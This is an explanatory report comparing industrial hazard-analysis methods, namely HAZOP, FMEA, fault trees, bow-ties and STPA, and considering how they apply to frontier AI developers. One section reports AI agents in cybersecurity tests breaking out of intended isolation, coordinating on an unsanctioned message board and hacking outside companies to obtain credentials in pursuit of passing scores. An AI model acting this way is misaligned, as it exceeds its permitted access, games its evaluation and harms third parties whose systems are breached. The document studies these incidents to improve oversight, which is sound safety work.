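# Structured hazard identification, safety review boards and speaking up at AI developers

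## What are these practices, and why are AI developers asked to adopt them?

Organisations that run dangerous technology use structured hazard identification, safety review boards and speaking up to try to find out what could go wrong and stop in time. Chemical plants, airlines, nuclear power stations and navies all use some form of these three practices. Structured hazard identification is a search for dangers that follows a fixed procedure and records what the searchers considered. A safety review board is a standing group with members from several functions of an organisation. It examines the safety evidence for a piece of work and either advises on or decides whether the work may proceed. Speaking up means raising a safety concern with someone who has the power to act on it.

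Researchers in AI governance want frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to adopt practices from these industries. The request became harder to dismiss in 2026, when it emerged that models under test at four such companies had broken into outside organisations' computers.

### Loss, hazard, risk and safeguard

A hypothetical chemical works keeps solvent in a large tank. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible regard as unacceptable, and in this example it is a fire that kills a worker. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough circumstances, such as flammable solvent covering the floor after the tank overflows. The spill may do no damage on an empty site on a cold night, but it may kill someone if it is next to a welder's torch. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent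 the hazard or limit its harm. Examples are a switch that closes the inlet valve when the tank is full, a wall that holds the spill, and a rule against welding while the tank fills.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) favours the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety from the international standards bodies, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk more broadly as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad. Under that definition, a missed sales target is also a risk, and a manager can weigh it against a fire in the same assessment.

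An example with invented numbers shows how the terms fit together. If the tank overflows once in ten years and one overflow in fifty meets a spark, the works can expect a fire every 500 years. Adding a shut-off switch that fails one time in a hundred lengthens the interval to 50,000 years. But if the switch and the gauge on the operator's panel depend on the same float, and the overflows happen because that float sticks, the switch fails whenever it is needed. The interval is then 500 years again, and nobody could learn this from the switch's own test record.

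### Three practices, one chain

The operator on the night shift is most likely to see the gauge stick, but may find it hard to tell the supervisor because the operator is junior, the fault looks trivial and a delivery is late. If the operator does speak up, a team can examine the report using a fixed method. The team goes through the drawing of the tank part by part, asks what would happen if each part gave a wrong reading, and finds that the gauge and the switch share a float. The team records this and names the person who must deal with it. A review board from operations, maintenance and safety then considers the record and rules that nobody may fill the tank until fitters have installed a second float.

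Each practice depends on the other two. If the operator doesn't report the faulty gauge, the team works from a drawing on which the gauge works perfectly. If no team investigates the report, the supervisor has only a complaint about a needle, taps the glass, and the next shift has to start over. If no board can halt the filling, the works has an accurate description of the hazard but the tank keeps filling, because the only people who could stop it have a delivery to make. Operators who see that happen may not bother to report the next fault.

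Formal standards divide the work more finely. In the scheme that Ziosi and colleagues use, an organisation first plans, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe the consequences are, compares the result with the limit it set, and reduces the risk until it falls within that limit. The order matters because a manager who sees the estimate first can choose a limit that suits the delivery date.

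### From training to release

A safety review board could refuse approval at several stages of work on a frontier AI model. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data, then fine-tunes it, training it further to shape its behaviour. Much of this fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Staff and outside contractors run evaluations, which test what the model can do, including skills that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computers. The results help the developer choose safeguards, for example classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom and in what form.

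The evaluations can themselves be dangerous. Developers leave off many of a model's usual safeguards when they test its hacking skill, because they want to measure everything the underlying model can do. OpenAI gave this reason in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), as did Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which added that the practice is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained. Some models are therefore least restrained inside the company, before any customer has used them.

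AI developers also use their own models inside the company, often before public release, for instance to write the company's software. This is called internal deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment broadly enough to include it, as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. If a company reviews models only when a public release is near, the review comes too late to prevent harm during tests or internal use, and models that the company never means to release are not reviewed at all.

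Developers have two kinds of document for such decisions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions, and it applies to all of the company's frontier models. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one and four had done so. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a single system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers such as the board of directors use it to decide whether to go ahead.

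A safety case must state an objective, argue that the system meets it, supply evidence for the argument and specify the conditions under which the argument holds. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No test can directly measure a chance that small, so the case depends heavily on the argument, which in their sketch is that the model is unable to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

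It is uncertain whether safety cases prevent accidents, even in the industries where they began. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics object that an adequate safety case is very hard to write and review, so the document can give false assurance.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, meaning that each copy of a model worked through its task over many steps using a computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they gained both. Between July 11 and July 13, without human direction, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited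 amount of internal data.

The best count of the agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for a way to get a passing score, often on tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. A board that met only to approve releases would therefore not have reviewed that model.

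OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was under way. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on July 19 about unusual activity in its own research systems led to an investigation. On July 20 the two companies compared their findings, and some of the credentials matched. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

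OpenAI staff had noticed some warning signs. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. On June 27, on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the test run did not need to stop. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. All of this is OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, but their remit did not cover the company's investigation process or planned remedies. California did not sue over the attack until November, as AFP reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

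The older industries' methods might have helped, though there is reason for doubt. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events, and the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws that no team could have listed in advance. But a hazard is a state, and a team can describe a state without knowing every route into it. Somebody could have written down "Agents reach the internet while their safeguards are off" before the first test began. A search of past results would also have shown that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A team that goes through a design step by step would have had reason to consider what a very persistent agent does with a task that has no solution.

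OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard that it did not use in these tests. It already ran automated monitors over its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring techniques with the incident in mind.

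After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments, had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. The six runs amount to about one in 23,500, so someone who read a thousand of the transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding one.

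Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). At Anthropic and Meta, configuration errors had left the models with internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier. The errors at Anthropic and Meta are more familiar to people who study industrial accidents, because they resemble a valve that everyone believed was shut but nobody had checked.

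The team that studied the solvent tank had advantages that frontier AI developers lack. It had a complete drawing of a tank that did not change from day to day, and chemists know how solvent burns. The hazard was also passive, whereas the agents in July searched for flaws in the software around them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety standards start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. They add that most risk management standards for AI date from before such models existed, and that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. Which parts of the older industries' practice depend on conditions that AI developers lack?

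## How do structured hazard-identification methods work?

To search a system for hazards, a team needs a description of it, and each of the main methods requires a different kind. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team takes a drawing of the design and asks how each part could depart from what the designers intended. For failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team needs a list of components and the ways each can break. For fault trees and bow-tie diagrams, the team starts with one bad event and works back to its causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team maps the commands that people and machines give one another and looks for commands that would be dangerous even if nothing had broken.

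A single imaginary reactor can illustrate all of these methods. A pump slowly feeds a chemical into a steel vessel, where it reacts with the liquid inside. The reaction gives off heat, and cold water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries it away. If the water stops, the liquid gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel.

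### HAZOP

Engineers at ICI, a British chemical company, devised HAZOP in the 1960s, when the company was rapidly building bigger plants and having trouble with them. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that one plant took about three years to reach full capacity and that ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. The engineers borrowed from method study, a technique for improving factory work by going through a job and challenging each step. Crawley traces the first attempt to the design of a phenol plant in 1964. According to *Safety first* (Society of Chemical Industry, 2016), three people met three days a week for four months to do it. ICI tried out the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968.

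H. G. Lawley of ICI published the first description of HAZOP in 1974, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, and the Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* reports that other companies took more interest after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, was a keen advocate of the method but did not claim to have invented it. He credited others at ICI, according to *In Memory of Trevor Kletz*, a tribute from the Safety and Reliability Society.

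Under the current international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the team first divides the design into parts small enough that it can state what each one is supposed to do. A part may be a length of pipe, a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract. Chemical engineers usually call each part a node, and they call the statement of what it should do the design intent. Nodes should be smaller for more complex or dangerous systems.

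The team then lists the properties that matter at that node, such as flow, temperature, pressure and composition, and combines each with guide words. A guide word is a prompt for one type of departure from the design intent. The standard gives seven basic guide words, which the team could apply to the reactor's cooling water as follows.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in the cooling-water pipe |
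|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention happens | No water flows |
| More | Too much of something | The water is too warm |
| Less | Too little of something | The flow is too weak |
| As well as | Something extra happens | The water carries rust |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | Water reaches only half of the jacket |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Water runs back towards the pump |
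| Other than | Something else happens instead | Air fills the pipe |

Further guide words, such as "early", "late", "before" and "after", cover timing and order. Some combinations make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", and the leader can strike them out before the meeting. The review can still take a long time. Four properties and seven guide words give 28 combinations for one pipe. A plant with 60 such pipes has 1,680 combinations, which would take the team 84 hours at three minutes each.

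"As well as", one of the less obvious guide words, proved useful in a 1984 study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform in the North Sea. The design included a diverter, a pipe that vents shallow pockets of gas away from the rig. Crawley reports that the guide word led the team to see that the bends in the pipe would erode, and the engineers changed the design.

#### Who is in the room

The standard's first edition, which Britain adopted as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. The designer explains how the system should behave and how it would respond to a deviation. A user, such as a plant operator, describes what happens in practice. Specialists and maintenance staff join when needed, and a recorder writes down the findings. The leader should have experience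 of HAZOP and no close ties to the project. In New South Wales, where a HAZOP can be a condition of planning consent, the developer typically needs government approval for its choice of chair, according to the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011).

Much depends on the leader. Crawley complains that in the 1980s many leaders had little training and just read out guide words in a staccato manner. He thinks the leader should challenge what people say without supplying answers, and should notice when someone raises an eyebrow or slightly shakes their head because they disagree but lack the confidence to say so. He also warns that a team can tire within five minutes, and says the leader should then stop the meeting, even halfway through a node.

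#### One node from start to finish

The team has chosen the pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The designer explains that the pipe must deliver enough cold water to keep the liquid below 90°C whenever the feed is running. The leader then combines "no" with "flow".

"No flow" is a deviation, and pump failure is one of its causes. Lihoutech points out this difference, which beginners can easily miss. A team that started with "the pump fails" would think about pumps, whereas starting with "no flow" prompts someone from maintenance to mention the hand valve that fitters close when they clean the pipe.

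Next the team works out the consequences, ignoring the safeguards at first. Without water the reaction runs away, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst within minutes. The team then considers which safeguards exist and whether they would work. The electrical engineer points out that the spare pump shares a power supply with the main one, so a power cut would stop both. There is also a relief valve to let out excess pressure, but nobody in the room knows whether it is large enough for a runaway reaction. The recorder fills in the worksheet.

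| Cause of "no flow" | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power cut stops the pump | Runaway reaction, vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm, relief valve. The spare pump would stop too | Connect the spare pump to a separate supply | Electrical engineer |
| A fitter leaves the hand valve shut | As above | High-temperature alarm, relief valve | Install a trip that stops the feed if the water stops | Instrument engineer |
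| Rust blocks the pipe | As above | High-temperature alarm, relief valve | Set an interval for inspecting the pipe | Maintenance manager |
| Any of these | As above | Relief valve, capacity unknown | Test how fast the pressure rises and check the valve's size | Process chemist |

The NSW Department of Planning advises the team to concentrate on finding problems and leave difficult solutions for later. This makes the last column important. Under the BSI text, every question the team leaves open needs the name of the person who must answer it. The leader usually has no authority to make anyone act on the findings, so someone with enough authority should take on that responsibility before the study begins.

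The BSI text describes two ways to keep the record. The recorder can write down only the problems, which is quicker, or the result of every combination of guide word and property. A later reader of the shorter record cannot tell whether the team considered "reverse flow" and found it harmless or never considered it.

The example resembles a real accident at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, where a reactor exploded in December 2007 and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) attributed the explosion to a runaway reaction that probably resulted from an inadequate cooling system. TheBigRedGuide's *CSB releases new runaway safety video* mentions a blocked water pipe or a failed valve as possible causes. T2 was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive that day. According to *Explosion T2 Laboratories*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE),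 the operator had a colleague telephone the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 pm, and the reactor burst ten minutes later. The investigators found no evidence that T2 had ever carried out a HAZOP, according to ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023).

A HAZOP team at T2 would almost certainly have reached "no flow" of cooling water. But the CSB also found that the company did not recognise the hazards of its own process, so the team might still have underestimated the consequences. In 2024, a runaway reaction killed two workers at a food-colouring plant in Kentucky. The company's failure to recognise the danger contributed to that accident too, and the reactor's relief system could not cope with such a reaction, according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). Guide words prompt a team to ask what happens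 when cooling stops, but someone still has to know the chemistry or arrange a test.

Another limit is that a HAZOP team considers only what appears on the drawing, so it will miss a temporary hose that the night shift has fitted. The BSI text recommends holding the study just before the designers freeze the design, when the drawing has enough detail to answer the team's questions but changes are still possible. It also calls for another review whenever someone proposes a change that could affect safety. Because the team examines one node at a time, it can also miss a hazard that involves several nodes. In principle the team can follow each deviation into the next node, but the BSI text says that teams frequently do not.

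### FMEA and the risk priority number

A HAZOP team starts from a deviation and works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. An FMEA team works only forward, supposing that one component has failed in a particular way and following the effects through the rest of the system. The BSI text suggests using the methods together, with an FMEA examining a piece of equipment in depth if a HAZOP shows that safety depends heavily on it.

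The team records its results in a table with one row for each way a component can fail. Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection measures how hard the failure is to notice in time, so a high rating is bad. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. Here are two invented rows for the reactor.

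| Component and failure | Effect | How staff would notice | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve sticks shut | Vessel bursts in a runaway | Yearly test | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Seal on cooling pump drips | Puddle on the floor | Weekly inspection | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

Both failures score 120, although the relief valve failure can kill people and the other only leaves a puddle. A team that ranks failures by score alone has no reason to deal with the valve first. If the plant then tests the valve more often and the detection rating falls from 4 to 3, the valve's score drops to 90 and the puddle takes priority.

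The ratings are only rankings. An effect rated 10 is worse than one rated 3, but the scale doesn't show how much worse. If the 3 is a puddle and the 10 is a death, the death is far more than three times as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measurements, so a low rating on one scale can cancel out a very high rating on another. A team can avoid the worst results of multiplying by sorting failures by severity first and using the product only to order failures of similar severity.

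The other limitation of FMEA, which a better scoring system would not remove, is that the team considers failures one at a time. The team can therefore miss failures that cause harm only in combination, such as a relief valve sticking shut and the reactor losing its cooling.

### Fault trees and shared causes

Analysts draw a fault tree to study combinations of failures. They write the event they fear at the top, put the events that could cause it underneath, and join them with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

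Suppose the chemist has found that the relief valve is too small to stop a runaway from bursting the vessel. Until fitters replace it, the plant relies on two automatic trips that shut off the feed, one when the cooling water stops and the other when the temperature gets too high. "Reactor bursts" then sits above an AND gate with three events below it: the cooling fails, the low-flow trip fails and the high-temperature trip fails. "Cooling fails" sits above an OR gate, because a stopped pump, a closed valve or a blocked pipe would each be enough to cause it.

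With invented figures, the analysts can now calculate the risk. In any year there is a 5% chance that the pump stops, a 3% chance that someone leaves the valve shut and a 2% chance that the pipe blocks. For an OR gate with independent causes, they multiply the chances that each event does not happen and subtract the result from one:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.097, or 9.7%

This is slightly less than the sum of the three figures, because two of the events may happen in the same year.

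For an AND gate, they multiply the chances of the events themselves. If each trip fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of the time. Multiplying this by the 9.7% chance of losing the cooling gives a burst about once in 100,000 years.

However, the trips may not be independent. They may draw power from the same circuit, or one technician may have set both of them wrongly on the same morning. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each trip's failures come from a cause that disables both. Shared causes then make both trips fail 0.1% of the time. Each trip also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and those failures coincide 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008% of the time. The total is

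0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

The trips therefore fail together nearly eleven times as often as first calculated, and the works can expect a burst about once in 9,500 years. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a third trip of the same kind would help very little if those causes could disable it too. The works would do better to buy a trip of a different design, connect it to another circuit and have a different technician set it.

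The solvent tank whose gauge and shut-off switch depended on one float was an extreme case, because every failure that mattered had the same cause. A single cause can also start an accident and disable the safeguard against it. A power cut that stops the cooling pump may disable the trips as well, unless engineers have designed them to shut off the feed when they lose power. The analysts must write "power cut" in both places on the tree and treat it as a single event. More careful arithmetic won't reveal the link, because the calculation relies on whatever independence they assumed when they drew the tree.

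### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of an event on one page. The knot in the middle is the moment when staff lose control, for example when the reactor becomes too hot for the cooling water to bring the temperature back down. Lines run into the knot from the left, one for each cause, and the analyst marks on each line the safeguards that could interrupt it. The low-flow trip goes on the line from "pump stops". On the right, lines run out to the possible consequences, such as a burst vessel or a toxic cloud. The safeguards on that side limit the harm and might include a larger relief valve, a blast wall and an alarm to evacuate the building.

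The left half of a bowtie diagram is a simplified fault tree, usually without gates or probabilities. The right half resembles an event tree, in which analysts trace what could follow an event, with a branch at each safeguard for whether it works. The diagram is easier to read than a full fault tree. A maintenance manager can see which safeguards their team looks after, and a line with only one safeguard is easy to spot.

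A bow-tie diagram's simplicity can mislead. Two trips that share a circuit look like independent barriers when drawn on the same line, unless the analyst adds a note. Most bow-ties also leave out how often each safeguard fails, so a reliable trip and a rule that operators routinely ignore may look equally effective.

### STPA

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties have a more basic limitation. All three trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume that a clear event triggers each one. Analysts may then miss dangers that develop gradually or arise from interactions between parts that are working properly.

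Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA for such cases. She argues that accidents arise from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. On this view, a system stays safe as long as the people and machines controlling it enforce certain constraints, such as keeping a reactor below a given temperature. They may fail because something broke, because they had the wrong information, or because they gave a sensible command at the wrong time. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) describes the method in four stages, which can also be applied to the reactor.

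First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For example, one loss is the death of a worker, and a corresponding hazard is that the reactor gets too hot for the cooling water to control. They then restate the hazard as a constraint that the reactor must stay below that temperature.

Second, they draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. At the imaginary works, the production manager sets the schedule, the operator starts and stops each batch, and a computer controls the feed pump and the cooling valve. Arrows pointing down the map represent commands, and those pointing up represent feedback, such as temperature readings, alarms and the operator's end-of-shift report.

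Third, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. They look for four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for the computer's command to open the cooling valve wider.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The feed starts but the computer leaves the valve almost closed |
| The controller gives the command and this causes a hazard | The computer opens the valve too far, the liquid gets too cold to react, and unreacted chemicals build up |
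| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The computer opens the valve only after the reaction has begun to run away |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The computer closes the valve before the reaction has finished |

At this stage the analysts do not ask why the computer would behave in these ways or whether a safeguard would help. The second row shows why it is useful to go through every kind of behavior. Extra cooling can be dangerous, because chemicals that build up may all react at once if the liquid later warms, but few people would think of that.

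In the fourth stage the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. In the first row, the thermometer might be stuck, or the valve might not respond to the command. These are broken parts, and an FMEA team would probably find them too. But suppose the programmers also wrote a rule that after any alarm the computer must keep all its settings unchanged until the operator has investigated. The rule seems cautious. The computer starts the feed, and a second later, before it has opened the cooling valve, an alarm sounds because a gearbox elsewhere in the plant is low on oil. The computer keeps all its settings, so the feed continues and the valve stays almost closed.

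Nothing in the reactor's control system has failed. The alarm was correct, the computer followed its program and the valve stayed where it should. The low-flow trip does not act, because some water is still flowing. The high-temperature trip eventually stops the feed, but the vessel may already contain enough unreacted material to run away. To prevent a runaway, the plant has to change the rule so that an alarm stops the feed instead of leaving it on, since more reliable components would make no difference.

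STPA analysts also examine people and departments. For example, the production manager might shorten the schedule without knowing that operators need the extra time to check the valves. The operators may know this, but if the map has no arrow from them to the manager for reporting it, the analysts have found a problem before anyone operates the reactor.

Supporters of STPA sometimes overstate how much the older methods miss. Mylius presents it as a way to fill gaps left by FMEA and HAZOP, which is more convincing for FMEA than for HAZOP. A HAZOP team can begin its search without assuming that a part has failed. It could combine "less" with "flow" and name the computer's rule as a cause, if someone in the room knew about the rule. HAZOP also works on written procedures. Crawley describes a HAZOP study of a procedure for adding chemicals to a batch, which concluded that the original procedure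 was itself dangerous. STPA's advantage is that analysts must list every command and consider when it would be unsafe, so they depend less on someone remembering the rule.

Structured methods still depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to let others check the judgements. HAZOP teams also use judgement when they decide which properties of a node to examine.

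No method guarantees that a team will find every hazard, and the BSI text advises against relying on HAZOP alone for a complex system. Because the methods start from different descriptions of the system, a hazard that a team overlooks with one method may be obvious with another.

| Method | What the team needs first | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | An accurate drawing, and a statement of what each part should do | Departures from the design in flows of material or data, or in the steps of a procedure | Anything absent from the drawing, and hazards that involve several parts at once |
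| FMEA | A list of components and the ways each can fail | Single failures and their effects | Combinations of failures, and accidents in which every part works |
| Fault tree | One event to explain, its possible causes and, for a calculation, failure rates | Combinations of failures, and the safeguards that matter most | Events that nobody thought to put at the top, and shared causes that nobody looked for |
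| Bow-tie | One event, with its causes, consequences and safeguards | Causes or consequences with too few safeguards | Shared causes, and differences in how reliable the safeguards are |
| STPA | A map of controllers, commands and feedback | Unsafe commands, missing feedback, and dangers that arise when every part works | How likely each accident is, and controllers absent from the map |

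## How many hazards do the methods find?

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real plant or hospital, so researchers cannot measure what share of them a team has found. Instead, they compare the team's list with another incomplete source, such as another team's list, the accidents that staff have reported, or the results of a different method. The studies are few and mostly small.

### Two teams with the same task

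The clearest test took place in hospitals. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two teams recruited in 2009 at two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Of the 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff invited, 14 took part. Each team carried out its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin. Staff have to monitor the level of these antibiotics in the blood because too high a dose can harm the patient.

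The teams agreed about the process, which both divided into five main steps, but not about how it could fail. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. Together they identified 83, so a trust that relied on either team alone would have missed 33. The teams' ratings also differed markedly, so they would have dealt with different failures first.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures neither team listed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. In the hospitals, the second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the second team was just as likely to think of any other failure, then its own 50 failures are about 34% of all that exist:

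50 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 147

That would leave 64 failures that nobody wrote down. The true number could be higher, because both teams probably thought of the obvious failures, which inflates the overlap. It could be lower if the teams described some of the same failures in different words, or if the two hospitals had different problems.

Both teams missed some of the same failures. Shebl and colleagues looked up three years of incident reports from the same trust and found 22 about the process the teams had studied. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved prescriptions for the wrong route into the body, and seven involved doses that patients never received. Missed doses were the most common kind of incident in the reports, but neither team had mentioned them. A HAZOP team that combined "no" with "dose" would probably have thought of them in the first few minutes,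 as would anyone who had read the trust's incident reports before the meeting.

The teams found 59% (13 out of 22) of the failures that staff reported, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all hazards they found, because staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, hospital reporting systems picked up about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records. The failures that staff notice and report may also be the easiest for a team to imagine.

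The teams' ratings matched the incident reports poorly. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also rated the severity of most failures between five and seven out of ten, although the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since the teams were rating possible outcomes and the staff had seen actual ones. But small disagreements can change the risk priority number a lot. A failure rated 3 for severity and 8 for both probability and detection scores 192, and one more point of severity raises it to 256. If severity is rated 8 and probability 3 instead, the score is still 192, but one more point of severity raises it only to 216.

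### STPA against the older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups studied the software that controls train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to list safety requirements, meaning things the software must or must not do.

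| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The students listed the most requirements with STPA, and the differences between the methods in the first column were statistically significant. STPA also took the longest, but they still found slightly more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA.

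Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find. Here it means the share of the requirements that the students found with any of the three methods, so a requirement that all three groups missed doesn't lower any method's score. The three figures also add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no requirement appeared on two lists for the same system, or if the researchers counted a requirement again each time it appeared. The column can therefore be used to rank the methods, but not to measure how complete an STPA is.

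The experiment also produced only nine results, three for each method, rather than 21 independent ones, because the researchers scored the list that each group agreed on. They sorted the requirements into types partly by using a classification from a book by Leveson, which may have helped her own method in the second column. The fault tree groups were also at a disadvantage, because a tree built around one event is poorly suited to listing everything that software must do.

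Other features of the experiment may have limited how many hazards the students found with STPA. They came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time. They were also beginners, and STPA seems hard to learn. Google trains its software engineers in the method, and *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. In the experiment, STPA took longer than the traditional methods, although Leveson and John Thomas claim in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that it takes much less time. Their claim may be true for experts.

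Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found less difference between the two methods. They studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already carried out an STPA. Another then carried out an FMEA from the same documents, without reviewing the STPA results. The researchers estimated that the two analyses took about the same time and judged the results to be similar.

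Only one analyst used each method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. The hospital teams both used FMEA but shared only a third of the failures they identified, so two analysts could easily differ for reasons unrelated to their methods. The finding of similarity also depends on the judgement of the researcher who carried out the STPA, who decided which hazards on the two lists were the same. The FMEA analyst then checked the matches.

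Earlier comparisons were more favorable to STPA. In one, analysts applied it to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people making these comparisons had created STPA or helped develop it. They also compared their work with analyses that others had already finished, and a second analyst may find it easier to look where the first did not.

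Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the study by Sulaman and colleagues included HAZOP, and the results for FMEA don't show how well it would do. HAZOP teams might do better than the hospital teams because guide words force them to consider omissions, or they might disagree with each other just as much.

### Google's pilot

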